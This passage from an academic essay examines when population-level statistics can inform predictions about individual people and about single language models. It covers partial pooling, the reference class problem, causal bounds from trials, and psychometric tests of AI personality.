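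Survey data can still be a useful starting point. Chen and colleagues took the shared part of their model from a survey of 5,347 people who each answered once, and their predictions improved when they added the students' own deviations to it. In the example with the survey slope of 0.60, partial pooling would put about 62% of the weight on the client's estimate and reduce the expected squared error to 0.038, lower than with her data alone. But to choose that weight, the psychologist has to know roughly how far the survey's slope is from the slopes within people, and can learn that only from repeated measurements.

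### People far from the average

Critics can accept these calculations and still object that expected squared error is itself an average over people. Suppose one client's kindness and honesty are unrelated from day to day, so her true slope is 0. The group average of 0.30 has a squared error of 0.09, worse than the 0.0625 expected from her own data. Partial pooling is only slightly better than the group average, with an expected squared error of 0.068, and its estimate of her slope averages 0.26.

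In the example, only about 1 in 80 clients has a true slope more than 0.25 from the average, the distance beyond which a client's own data predict her better than the average does. The psychologist can't identify these clients, because someone with an estimated slope of 0 is much more likely to be a typical client with a noisy estimate. The group average is therefore still the psychologist's best starting point, but it will mislead her about the clients for whom individual treatment matters most.

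The same unevenness appears in real data. In the consumer price data of Pesaran and colleagues, pooled forecasts were the most accurate for 20% of the categories and the least accurate for 40%, with especially large errors where a category's coefficients were far from the average. *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives* tested group models that predicted adolescents' emotions from text. The models explained between 11% and 38% of the variance overall, but they performed considerably worse when scored separately for each adolescent, and their performance varied widely between adolescents. The models may have done better overall partly because they could tell unhappy adolescents from happier ones, which doesn't help detect when one of them is getting worse.

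Partial pooling reduces the risk because it gives the client's own data more weight as they accumulate. In the example, the client whose true slope is 0 would on average get an estimate of 0.15 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 400. Empirical Bayes was not the least accurate method for any of the 187 price categories. But for a client with only 16 reports, 86% of the estimate comes from other people, so although it is a good prediction of her slope, it contains very little evidence about her in particular.

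## What population frequencies say about a single case

When 86% of an estimate for one client comes from other people, a critic can fairly ask whether it is about her at all. The question is more pressing when we predict standing, because we may not have measured the trait in her and must then rely entirely on how it correlates with another trait in other people. Defenders of group data can answer that this use requires her to be exchangeable with the people studied, rather than requiring ergodicity. Exchangeable means that nothing we know about her sets her apart from them.

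### From a correlation to a probability

Suppose kindness and honesty have a between-person correlation of 0.3, and a stranger from the same population scores one standard deviation above average in kindness. If the scores follow a normal distribution, we can work out the probability that she is also above average in honesty:

1. Among people with her kindness score, honesty is on average 0.3 standard deviations above the population mean.
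2. These people still differ in honesty. Their scores have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.954.
3. The population mean therefore lies 0.3/0.954 = 0.314 of their standard deviations below their own mean, and about 62% of a bell curve lies above such a point.

So 62% of people who are as kind as the stranger are more honest than average. If her kindness score is all we know about her, we have no reason to treat her differently from any of them. Our probability that she is more honest than average is then also 62%, up from 50% before we knew her score.

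| Between-person correlation | Chance of being above average on the second trait, one standard deviation above on the first | The same, two standard deviations above on the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 98% |

None of the steps involves change over time. The stranger's probability would still be 62% if everyone's kindness and honesty were fixed for life, or if everyone were less honest on their kinder days, as long as the correlation of 0.3 was between people's usual levels.

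The 62% measures our uncertainty about whether the stranger is more honest than average, not a tendency in her, because she either is or isn't. We can still check such probabilities by making the same prediction for 1,000 people with her score. About 620 of them should be more honest than average.

Exchangeability can fail when a finding from one group is applied to another. A correlation among students, for example, may not hold among pensioners. Job applicants who know that an employer wants kind staff may exaggerate their kindness, so a high score from an applicant is weaker evidence than the same score in an anonymous survey. New information can also end exchangeability, even if the person hasn't changed. Once we learn that the stranger has a conviction for fraud, 62% is no longer the right figure for her, although it is still correct for people about whom we know only that they are kind.

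### Lamiell's objection

The psychologist James Lamiell denies that we can infer one person's probability from a population frequency. His 2019 book, *Psychology's Misuse of Statistics and Persistent Dismissal of its Critics*, uses the example of a doctor who knows that about 85% of patients improve on penicillin. Lamiell grants that she may be well advised to prescribe it, but denies that she knows her patient has an 85% chance of improving. He takes a probability to be a fact about a series of cases, never about a single case in it.

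According to Lundh (2025), in *Book review*, Lamiell used to teach students that the best personality measures correlate with behaviour at about 0.30 and so account for 9% of the variance. His students asked whether this meant that 9% of people were consistent, or that people were consistent 9% of the time. He had to answer no to both, and he concluded that no valid explanation of the correlation could answer a question about individuals.

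We can give the students something close to what they wanted by counting people. With a correlation of 0.3 and normally distributed scores, about 60% of people are on the same side of the average on both measures, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated. Lundh also recommends counting people. He cites a meta-analysis by Cuijpers and colleagues of 409 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, with 52,702 patients. In the meta-analysis, 42% of patients responded to the therapy and 19% responded in the control groups. Lundh calls this a report about individuals.

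Lamiell (2025) also disputes this in *Commentary on Lundh's (2025) Review of Psychology's Misuse of Statistics*. He argues that a percentage gives the size of a subset of a population, and that the subset is itself a population unless it has only one member. He calls such statistics "knowledge of no one". He also rejects Lundh's suggestion that a scatterplot could show how a correlation looks for each individual, because each person contributes only one point and a correlation can't be computed from one point.

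Lamiell is right about the scatterplot, and also that "42% responded" is not true of any one patient. But to predict a stranger's standing, we only need the frequency to be a good reason for a certain degree of confidence about her. It can be that without being a fact about her, since facts about one thing are often good evidence about another.

### Lundh's three replies

Lundh agrees that we can't generalise probabilistic findings from the population to the single case, but he disagrees with what he takes to be Lamiell's further conclusion, that population evidence has no bearing on the single case.

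His first reply appeals to the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis's Principal Principle, as Lundh states it, is that our confidence in a single case follows from the general probability of all such cases. A doctor who knows that 85% of patients improve should therefore be 85% confident that this patient will. But Lewis was writing about objective chance, which differs from a population frequency. If a patient's biology already settles whether penicillin will work, her chance is 0 or 1, whatever happens to other patients. To get from the frequency to 85% confidence, we also have to assume that the doctor knows nothing that distinguishes this patient from the others. The Bayesian philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach included a condition of this kind, which amounts to exchangeability, in their own version of the inference.

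Lundh's second reply allows for the possibility that Lewis is wrong. James (2015), in *Beyond the Magical Thinking behind the Principal Principle*, rejects the inference from the general probability to the single case, but holds that people can still reason with probabilities by grouping one-off decisions. Someone who follows the better odds in each of many different decisions will probably do better overall, even if no probability applies to any single decision.

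James's example of a liver donor shows what this view leaves open. Between one and five donors in every 1,000 die after giving part of their liver. A surgeon who performs many of these operations can expect results close to that rate, but a donor has the operation once and either survives or dies. In *Beyond the Magical Thinking Behind the Principal Principle*, James warns that the surgeon's long-run odds are not the donor's, though he doesn't conclude that people should refuse to donate. The donor can treat the operation as one of the many risks she takes in her life, but if she dies, no later decision can make up for it.

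The third reply, from Lundh, is that Lamiell's view leads to an absurd conclusion. Lamiell had written that clinicians are right to resist treatment prescriptions based on trials. Lundh infers that any treatment would then be permissible, including those with no population-level evidence, such as exorcism, homeopathy and past-lives therapy.

Lamiell answers that he opposes binding prescriptions but accepts recommendations guided but not dictated by trials. He argues that if insurers or government agencies prescribe one treatment, they will in effect forbid others, and a client's options will depend on officials' beliefs instead of knowledge about the client. This is a fair correction, because the passage Lundh quotes refers to prescriptions.

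The correction also narrows the dispute considerably. If a trial can properly guide a recommendation to one client, then a population frequency has some bearing on her case, which is all Lundh's argument requires. Lamiell opposes prescriptions because no one can know from a trial whether a particular patient will benefit, but that is equally true when a therapist recommends a treatment. This uncertainty can be a reason to leave the final choice to therapists and clients, who may know things the trial did not measure, but it doesn't show that they should ignore the trial.

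### Statistics and the unique patient

Clinicians raised a similar objection long before Lamiell's book, saying that statistics are irrelevant to a unique patient. The psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl answered it in 1996 by imagining a patient whose doctor recommends a risky operation. The patient asks how often it works and how many people die from it, and the doctor replies that she is an individual, so percentages don't matter. Grove and Meehl think no patient should be satisfied with this answer.

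They also imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette with one of two revolvers. One has a single live round in its six chambers and the other has five. The prisoner will play only once, so there is no long run, but it would be absurd for him to say that it doesn't matter which revolver he picks.

The revolver example suits this argument especially well because, if the prisoner spins the cylinder, all six chambers are equally likely to end up under the hammer. Nothing comparable happens to a patient, so the surgeon needs other grounds for judging her risk by the results of earlier patients. The example still refutes the general claim that frequencies can't matter to someone who faces a risk once.

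Psychologists have also compared predictions clinicians make by weighing the facts of a case informally with predictions from formulas that combine those facts using weights based on earlier cases. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, analysed studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas and other mechanical methods were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians. The mechanical methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

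These comparisons are good evidence against relying on a clinician's impression that a patient is an exception, but weaker evidence against the ergodicity critique. The formulas used facts about the individual as well as data from other people, and they were compared with informal judgment, not with a statistical model of the individual's own time series.

### The broken leg

Meehl had earlier described a case in which anyone should overrule a formula. A sociologist's equation gives a professor a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then the sociologist learns that the professor has broken his leg and is immobilised in a hip cast. The professor is no longer exchangeable with the people whose data produced the equation, so the 0.84 no longer applies to him.

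Such facts can matter even if each is rare. A formula may leave out hundreds of unusual circumstances because each affects too few people, yet a sizable share of people may be in at least one. Critics who want psychologists to study the individual have a point here, because somebody has to look at the particular person to notice the cast.

Grove and Meehl reply that clinicians seem to see broken legs where there are none. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make 100 yes-or-no predictions and disagree on 20. If the clinician is right about 12 of those 20, the formula is right about the other 8, and the clinician makes four more correct predictions overall. So if clinicians were usually right when they disagreed with formulas, they would be more accurate overall, but the studies show that they generally are not.

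This doesn't prove that every kind of exception is a mistake. As Grove and Meehl acknowledge, many disagreements between clinicians and formulas arise because clinicians weigh ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, and these errors could hide a smaller number of good exceptions. They recommend a high threshold for overruling a formula. A hip cast easily meets it, because anyone can see the cast and knows what it prevents. When a therapist believes that a client's childhood makes her an exception, both the relevant facts and their effect are uncertain.

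### Which group does she belong to?

Even if nothing sets a person apart from a group, she belongs to many groups with different frequencies, each correct for its own group. This is the reference class problem. Grove and Meehl illustrate it with Meehl's own risk of dying within a year. An actuary could start with the death rate for white men aged 75, then raise the estimate because Meehl has a damaged heart valve. The estimate falls when the actuary considers that he is not overweight, walks five miles a day and has given up smoking. It rises again when the actuary includes his thickened heart muscle.

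The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. But reliability is a matter of degree, and classes shrink quickly as facts are added. Ten yes-or-no facts divide a population into 1,024 classes, so a survey of 5,000 people would average about five per class. A percentage near 62% from five people has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Partial pooling involves the same trade-off, because an estimate from a broad group leaves out what is particular to the person, while one from a narrow group has more sampling error.

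Classes can also overlap without either being narrower. Suppose that 55% of kind salespeople and 70% of kind people over 60 are more honest than average. Neither figure is right for a kind saleswoman of 65, and the true figure for people like her could be below 55% or above 70%. In such cases, Reichenbach advised collecting data on people who belong to both classes.

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the problem arise for other interpretations of probability as well as for frequentism. The problem also arises for researchers who study one person at a time. To predict a client's mood next Monday from the client's own records, a psychologist must choose whether to use all past days, only past Mondays, or only the days since the client changed jobs. Whichever days the psychologist chooses, the prediction assumes that next Monday is exchangeable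 with them. A person's own history is another reference class, and it becomes a poor one if the person has changed.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) offers a partial solution for anyone who makes many predictions at once. If two formulas give different probabilities for thousands of people, researchers can use the outcomes to find which formula is inaccurate and correct it. This can reduce the problem across a population, but it can't establish the one correct probability for a single individual.

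Prediction of standing is therefore reasonably defensible, because it doesn't require a probability that belongs to the stranger herself. The 62% is the right probability for someone who knows only her kindness score, and someone who knows more about her should use a different one.

### What random assignment adds

Even a good guess about where someone stands doesn't tell us what would happen if she changed. The effect of a course of therapy on a depressed client, for example, is the difference between how she would be with it and how she would be without it. Nobody can observe both, because she either has the therapy or doesn't.

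Random assignment avoids this problem for the average effect. The average of everyone's individual effects equals the average outcome if everyone had the therapy minus the average outcome if no one did. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups each a fair sample of all the patients, so each group's average outcome estimates one of these two averages, with some sampling error.

The argument doesn't require patients to be alike or stable over time, because random assignment balances the groups, as Adolf and Fried noted. But the resulting average applies only to patients like those in the trial.

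In *Person, Population, Mechanism. A Rejoinder to Critics*, Lundh (2024) says that trials show causality at the population level, but not for whom a treatment works or why. *Book review* adds a difficulty particular to psychotherapy, where each therapy in a trial is a large package of techniques and conversations, so a good result doesn't show which part helped.

Lamiell treats experiments on groups as a kind of demography. *Adoption of population-level statistical methods did transform psychological science* (2018), a commentary on an earlier statement of his view, objects that group experiments have produced considerable knowledge about how individuals process information. We can test a narrower version of this disagreement by asking how much two group percentages imply about the individuals they were computed from.

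### How many people does the therapy help?

Take the response rates that Lundh cites, 42% with therapy and 19% without, and treat them as the results of one ideal trial that was large enough for us to ignore sampling error. (In reality, they combine many trials with different control conditions.) With two possible outcomes, there are only four kinds of patient:

- those who respond either way
- those who respond only with therapy
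- those who respond only without it
- those who don't respond either way

The treated patients who respond belong to the first or second kind, so these two kinds together make up 42% of patients. The untreated patients who respond belong to the first or third kind, so those two together make up 19%. The trial doesn't reveal how many patients would respond either way. Call that percentage *a*. Then:

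- respond because of therapy: 42 − *a*
- fail to respond because of therapy: 19 − *a*

No percentage can be negative, so *a* is between 0 and 19. The table shows the two extremes and one case in between.

| Kind of patient | If *a* = 0 | If *a* = 10 | If *a* = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds either way | 0% | 10% | 19% |
| Responds because of therapy | 42% | 32% | 23% |
| Fails to respond because of therapy | 19% | 9% | 0% |
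| Doesn't respond either way | 39% | 49% | 58% |

Every column would produce the same trial results, so the therapy causes a response in at least 23% and at most 42% of patients. It prevents a response in at most 19%, and possibly in no one. The first share always exceeds the second by 23 percentage points, which is the average effect.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, derived general limits of this kind. If *p*₁ is the response rate with treatment and *p*₀ the rate without it, the share of people who respond because of treatment is at least *p*₁ − *p*₀ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most *p*₁ or 1 − *p*₀, whichever is smaller. The share cannot exceed 1 − *p*₀ because anyone the treatment helps would not have responded without it. Here *p*₁ is 42% and 1 − *p*₀ is 81%, so the upper limit is 42%. *Causes of effects* (2021) points out that experiments can determine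 an average effect but typically only set limits on shares like these.

Even these limits show that group results can reveal something about individual effects. If the trial is sound, at least 23 patients in every 100 respond because of the therapy, however much patients differ. Of the 42 in every 100 who respond when treated, at least 23 would not have responded otherwise, so the probability that therapy made the difference for a treated patient who responded is at least 23/42, or 55%. If we know that a patient is among the 81% who would not respond without therapy, her chance of responding with it is between 28% and 52%.

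A new client can make a reasonable choice without knowing which kind of patient she is. If she is exchangeable with the patients in the trial, she has a 42% chance of responding with therapy and a 19% chance without it. These two figures are the same in all three columns of the table. Cost, side effects, or other considerations could still lead her to decide against therapy.

### How to narrow the limits

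If the therapy never prevented a response, there would be no patients of the third kind, *a* would be 19, and exactly 23% would respond because of therapy. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It may be reasonable for a vaccine but is less obviously so for psychotherapy, since an unhelpful course of therapy might keep someone from finding help elsewhere. The response rates can't confirm the assumption, because they fit the first column of the table as well as the last.

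Mueller (2021) points out that the limits are often too wide to be informative, while the assumptions needed for an exact answer are often too strong to defend. He narrows the limits with a causal model and more information about the people. Suppose half the patients are under 40. Among them, 74% respond with therapy and 8% without it. Among the older half, 10% respond with therapy and 30% without it. The overall response rates are still 42% and 19%, but the rates by age imply that therapy prevents a response in at least 20% of older patients (10% of all patients) and causes one in at least 66% of younger patients (33% of all patients).

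A different split could limit the possible harm instead. Suppose 80% of mildly depressed patients respond with therapy and 38% without it, compared with 4% and 0% of severely depressed patients. If the two groups are equally large, the therapy prevents a response in at most 10% of all patients and helps between 23% and 33%.

Tian and Pearl also show how to combine a trial with data on people who choose for themselves. Suppose 55% of similar patients respond when they can decide whether to have therapy. Each of them either would have responded without therapy or responded because of it. Patients who would respond without therapy make up 19% of the population, so those who would respond only with it must make up at least 55 − 19 = 36%. The therapy would therefore prevent a response in at least 13%. This assumes that both sets of patients come from the same population and that having a choice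 doesn't itself help people recover.

None of these methods requires repeated measurements of each patient, but they only narrow the range for a group and don't identify which patients the therapy would help.

### Why a correlation is not enough for predicting change

We can apply the same kind of reasoning to a survey of kindness and honesty, where no one has assigned anything at random. Divide 100 people at the average of each trait. With a between-person correlation of 0.3, the result is roughly this:

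| | More honest than average | Less honest than average |
|---|---|---|
| Kinder than average | 30 | 20 |
| Less kind than average | 20 | 30 |

If we could make all 100 people kind, the 50 who are already kind would stay as they are, so 30 of them would be honest. We don't know how many of the other 50 would be honest, so the total could be anything from 30 to 80. If we made everyone unkind instead, the total would be between 20 and 70 by the same reasoning. Making everyone kind instead of unkind could therefore change the number of honest people by anything from −40 to +60.

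A larger survey would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from outcomes that nobody observed. If the same figures had come from an experiment that assigned people to be kind or unkind, we would know that the average effect was +20 percentage points, since 60% of the kind people and 40% of the unkind ones were honest.

A correlation has many possible causal explanations. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes how the psychologist John Richters analysed a correlation of 0.34 between marital discord and antisocial behaviour. Either could contribute to the other, directly or indirectly, or each could contribute to the other at the same time. A third factor could also produce the correlation without either influencing the other. Richters adds that different explanations may be true of different people, and that in some families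 antisocial behaviour might even reduce discord.

Kindness predicts honesty equally well whatever explains the correlation between them. Whether kindness makes people honest, honesty makes them kind or a strict upbringing produces both, a stranger one standard deviation above average in kindness has the same 62% chance of being more honest than average. But making her kinder would make her more honest only if kindness is the cause.

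Researchers can rule out some explanations by making causal assumptions. If they assume that upbringing is the only thing that affects both kindness and honesty, and that honesty doesn't affect kindness, they can compare people with the same upbringing and estimate the average effect of kindness on honesty. The estimate depends on those assumptions, which they can't verify from the correlation alone. An experiment needs fewer assumptions, but psychologists can't assign people a level of kindness. They can assign people to a course meant to make them kinder, but if those people become more honest, the course may have taught honesty directly.

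An employer who wants honest staff could therefore use the correlation between kindness and honesty to choose between applicants, if they answered the questionnaire as candidly as the people in the original survey did. But she would have no reason to expect a course in kindness to make her existing staff more honest unless she also had grounds for believing that kindness causes honesty.

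## Which defenses apply to a single AI system

If kinder people are also more honest, a developer might expect that training a language model to be kinder would make it more honest too, or fear that training it to be callous would make it deceitful. Both predictions infer the effect of a change from how traits cluster across people. They are riskier than an employer's prediction about her staff because the system that changes is not a person.

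A large language model is a program that continues a text. Developers train it to predict the next word in a vast amount of writing, mostly by people, and usually train it further to follow instructions. Training produces the fixed set of numbers that makes up the model. Every new conversation starts from the same numbers, and each reply depends on them, on the text so far (the prompt), and usually on random draws among likely words.

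Group data could support three inferences about such a system:

- From humans to an AI system: kinder people are more honest, so a kinder model will be more honest.
- From many AI systems to one: models that score high on kindness also score high on honesty, so this kind model is probably honest.
- From many outputs of one system to its later behavior: a model answered honestly in 950 of 1,000 test conversations, so it will answer honestly in about 95% of the next ones.

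The defenders of group data wrote about people, so applying their arguments to language models is mostly extrapolation. Measurement invariance is the main exception, because several research groups have tested it in language models.

| Defense | What carries over to an AI system | Grounds for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary | The logic, but no evidence that models resemble people | Reasoning |
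| Weaker conditions are enough | Only conditions that hold up when tested on models, and measurement invariance mostly has not | Published tests |
| Noise exaggerates differences | Little for a model's answers, more for training runs | Reasoning, supported by published tests |
| Group averages can beat a person's own data | Little, because a model's own data are cheap and many models are related | Reasoning, supported by published data |
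| Population frequencies apply to single cases | Nothing from human data, unless the model counts as a member of the human population | Reasoning, with mixed evidence |

### Logic without evidence of similarity

Adolf and Fried's argument is a matter of logic, so it holds for language models too, but it shows only that a model could differ from people in almost every respect and still share one association with them. To look for such a match, as Voelkle and colleagues did among people, a researcher would have to change the model's kindness repeatedly, by training or prompting, and record what happens to its honesty, and those records would make the human data unnecessary.

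People also share a biology and a long childhood among other people, which is some reason to expect that what holds for the 50 people in a study will hold for the next person. A language model shares people's language but not their biology or childhood, so the case for treating it like a person depends on language.

Ergodicity comes closest to holding when we predict a model's later behavior from its earlier outputs. If a researcher asks the same question in 1,000 conversations at once, she should get the same mix of answers as in 1,000 conversations spread over a month. The copies of the model are identical (homogeneity), and their weights don't change during the month (stationarity).

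However, ergodicity can easily fail. A long conversation is not stationary, because each reply depends on everything before it. Developers replace the model behind a product, and users ask questions that testers did not anticipate. A model's outputs before a training run also do not show how it will behave afterwards.

### Do personality questionnaires work the same way in language models?

To compare a model's kindness score with a person's, we need measurement invariance, meaning that the questionnaire items reflect the trait in the same way in both. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) report the most favorable early results in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, to 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. To vary the answers, they put a short description of an imaginary person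 before each question. They combined 50 descriptions with five versions of the instructions and five of the answer scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

Scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average in the two best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but the correlation was close to zero in most models without instruction training. Serapio-García and colleagues ran only an exploratory factor analysis because they did not consider a conventional one appropriate, partly because the same descriptions recurred across the simulated respondents. Over 72% of the items reflected the expected trait in the two best models, compared with fewer than 45% in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

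Sühr, Samadi and colleagues ran the stricter test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023). They used a 60-item Big Five questionnaire with 100 imaginary people per language model, and used the comparative fit index to measure how well the five-factor model fitted the answers. The index is 1 for a perfect fit and should be at least 0.95, but the values ranged from 0.24 to 0.58. They could not run a formal comparison between groups, because one makes sense only if the factor model fits each group.

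The results also show that high reliability can be misleading. Llama 2's answers had a reliability of up to 0.94, which is normally a sign of an excellent questionnaire, but the factor model fitted them very badly. The models also tended to agree with opposite statements, such as being an extravert and being an introvert.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, used a 60-item questionnaire covering honesty and five other traits. They collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models and compared them with answers from 365 people. The expected factor model gave impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, so its answers could not be analysed. On a second questionnaire, about traits such as cruelty and entitlement, the answers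 of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no common structure to analyse.

Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours*, likewise failed to recover the expected structure on scales of aggression, creativity and mood. This weakens the favorable 2023 results, because Serapio-García and colleagues used the same three scales as outside evidence that their personality scores were meaningful.

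*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that poor fit is a bad reason to dismiss a model's simulated personalities, since human groups often fail the same tests. The human samples in these studies also fit poorly, with indices of only 0.71 and 0.75. A low index therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks personality traits. But transferring a human finding to a model requires positive evidence that the questionnaire works in both, which the failure of some human groups doesn't provide.

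One questionnaire item illustrates a failure of invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 a Big Five questionnaire 100 times. Among people, the item about being inventive has a loading of 0.60 on openness, so openness accounts for 0.60², or 36%, of the variance in the answers. In GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, so openness accounts for only about 6% of the variance, and the model's answer to this item is a poor measure of openness.

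### A bias that looks like a trait

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these early studies. In the largest recent test, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. Ten of the models were proprietary systems available in spring 2026, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini.

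The test relies on the fact that about half of the items are reversed. A neurotic person should agree that she worries about things and disagree that she keeps her cool. Someone with a habit of choosing high numbers will agree with both. If θ is a respondent's trait level and *b* her bias, both measured from the middle of the scale, her expected answers are:

- ordinary items: *b* + θ
- reversed items: *b* − θ

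Across respondents, the covariance between the two averages is the variance of the bias *b* minus the variance of the trait θ. The correlation *r* is therefore negative when people differ more in the trait than in the bias, and positive when they differ more in the bias. The bias accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance.

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounts for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across all five traits, the shares were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. The bias was smaller in the proprietary models than in the others but still larger than in the average person. Meyer and colleagues doubt that it comes from a trained habit of agreeing with users, because some models tended to disagree.

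This result undermines inferences from many AI systems to one. Suppose kindness and honesty are unrelated across models, and bias accounts for 85% of the differences in the scores. If no items are reversed, the bias moves both scores in the same direction, and they will correlate at 0.85. If only the honesty items are reversed, the correlation will be −0.85. If each scale has equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, the bias cancels out and the correlation is zero. A researcher's choice of wording could therefore make kind models appear honest or dishonest.

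These failures might mean only that human traits are the wrong ones to look for. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about language model behaviors such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The answers of 25 models produced five factors that replicated well. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' behavior, the average correlation between questionnaire scores and those ratings was only 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, appeared far less guarded than the average model on the questionnaire, but the raters found it slightly more guarded.

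Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but with only 25 models even this result is compatible with no correlation. A questionnaire can therefore be consistent and designed for language models without showing how a model behaves.

The remaining weaker conditions concern effects rather than questionnaires. To show that kindness training generally makes models more honest, researchers would have to train many models and count how many become more honest. Studies showing that an effect has the same direction in every person provide no evidence about its direction in a model.

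### More answers do not remove sensitivity to wording

The noise defense works because a person can answer only a limited number of questions. But a language model can answer the same question 10,000 times, each time from the same starting state. If it agrees half the time, the standard error of that percentage is half a percentage point, so sampling error no longer explains why the model's results differ from those of people or other models.

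Sensitivity to the prompt remains. Suppose a model agrees 90% of the time with one wording of a question and 30% of the time with another. More conversations will make the estimates of the two percentages more precise but won't bring them closer together, because the gap is a real feature of how the model responds.

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports 100 repeated measurements of four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The models' scores shifted considerably between versions of the same questionnaires, while people's answers were highly stable. Contreras found that each model's scores hardly changed from run to run, with correlations of at least 0.965. But when the questions described a scenario and offered four responses, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on questions that asked for agreement with a statement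 (*r* = −0.067).

A version of the noise defense applies if we want a model's average over all reasonable wordings. Suppose the model's rate of agreement varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a researcher tries 20 wordings. Even if she runs a million conversations with each, the standard error of her average is about 20/√20, or 4.5 points, and she can reduce it only by trying more wordings.

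The same problem applies to training runs, which are more expensive to repeat. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. Thousands of conversations with one of those models give precise information about that model but still sample only one training run.

### Pooling data from related models

A group average predicts a person better than her own data only while her own data are scarce, and data on a language model rarely are. Suppose the rate of honest answers varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. For a model that is honest about half the time, each yes-or-no observation has a standard deviation of 50 points, so after 25 independent conversations the standard error is 50/√25, or 10 points. With more conversations than that, the model's own record predicts its honesty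 on similar questions better than the average of all other models does.

The average also contains less information than the number of models suggests. Sühr and colleagues point out in *Position* that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of which developers had built from very few pre-trained ones. If *n* models come from families of *m* members, and members of a family correlate at *r*, their average is only as precise as that of this many unrelated models:

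*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With 50 models in families of ten and a correlation of 0.8 within families, the effective sample size is 50/8.2, or about six. Contreras checked for such dependence by leaving out one developer's models at a time. Most of the structure remained, but the wordiness factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

A developer's existing models can be a poor basis for predicting a new one, even when the models share ancestry. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. The models' scores on that dimension ranged from −10.34 to 8.05. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54.

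Pooling is more promising for questions that require expensive training. If a developer can afford only one training run with a new model, results from similar experiments on other models may improve her estimate, just as other clients' slopes improve a psychologist's estimate for a client with 16 reports. But the results have to come from experiments that changed the trait, not from correlations between the models' questionnaire scores.

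### Can a language model belong to the human reference class?

A kind stranger has a 62% chance of being more honest than average if nothing we know sets her apart from the people in the survey. We can't assume the same figure for a kind language model, because we know many ways in which it differs from those people. In *Position*, Sühr and colleagues similarly argue that researchers calibrate questionnaires on a defined human population, which doesn't include language models.

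The best defense for a single AI system starts from its training data. If kind people are more often honest, their writing should show it, and a program that predicts text well should pick up the pattern. Peereboom and colleagues consider whether a language model may approximate either the population that wrote its training text or a single "average" individual. On the first view, a model contains something like a distribution of human writers, and a prompt selects some of them.

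On this view, a correlation among humans could even be used to predict how training changes a model. In the earlier example of 100 people, 50 are kind, 50 are honest, and 30 are both. Suppose a model imitates writers from this population in proportion to their numbers, and training it on kind replies makes it imitate only the kind ones. The share of honest writers it imitates would then rise from 50% to 60%, whether or not kindness causes honesty in anyone, because training would have selected a group in which honesty was already more common.

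Some evidence fits this picture. Serapio-García and colleagues had models answer as imaginary people, and in the larger instruction-trained models, higher agreeableness generally went with lower aggression, as it does in human data. In a separate experiment, they used adjectives in the prompt to raise or lower one Big Five trait at a time, and the other traits stayed relatively stable. That is weak evidence against the picture, because the Big Five are only weakly correlated in people.

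But these results show what models can imitate when prompted, and the developer wants to know how the model ordinarily behaves. The evidence on ordinary behavior is less favorable. Plisiecki and colleagues gave the models no role to play when they found their dominant dimension, which partly reflects how readily a model endorses statements about inner experience and bodily sensations, and partly how socially desirable its answers are. When they asked the models to answer as a typical human, the models tended to disagree less on the items most closely tied to the first of these tendencies. The researchers suggest that training after the initial text-prediction stage may produce such differences, but they didn't test this.

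We can therefore use the human reference class to form hypotheses about language models, but not yet to assign probabilities. To use the 60% figure, we would have to know that training selects among imitated writers, that it selects on kindness and little else, and that further training has preserved the link between kindness and honesty. Only experiments on models can test these claims.

### Changing one behavior and measuring others

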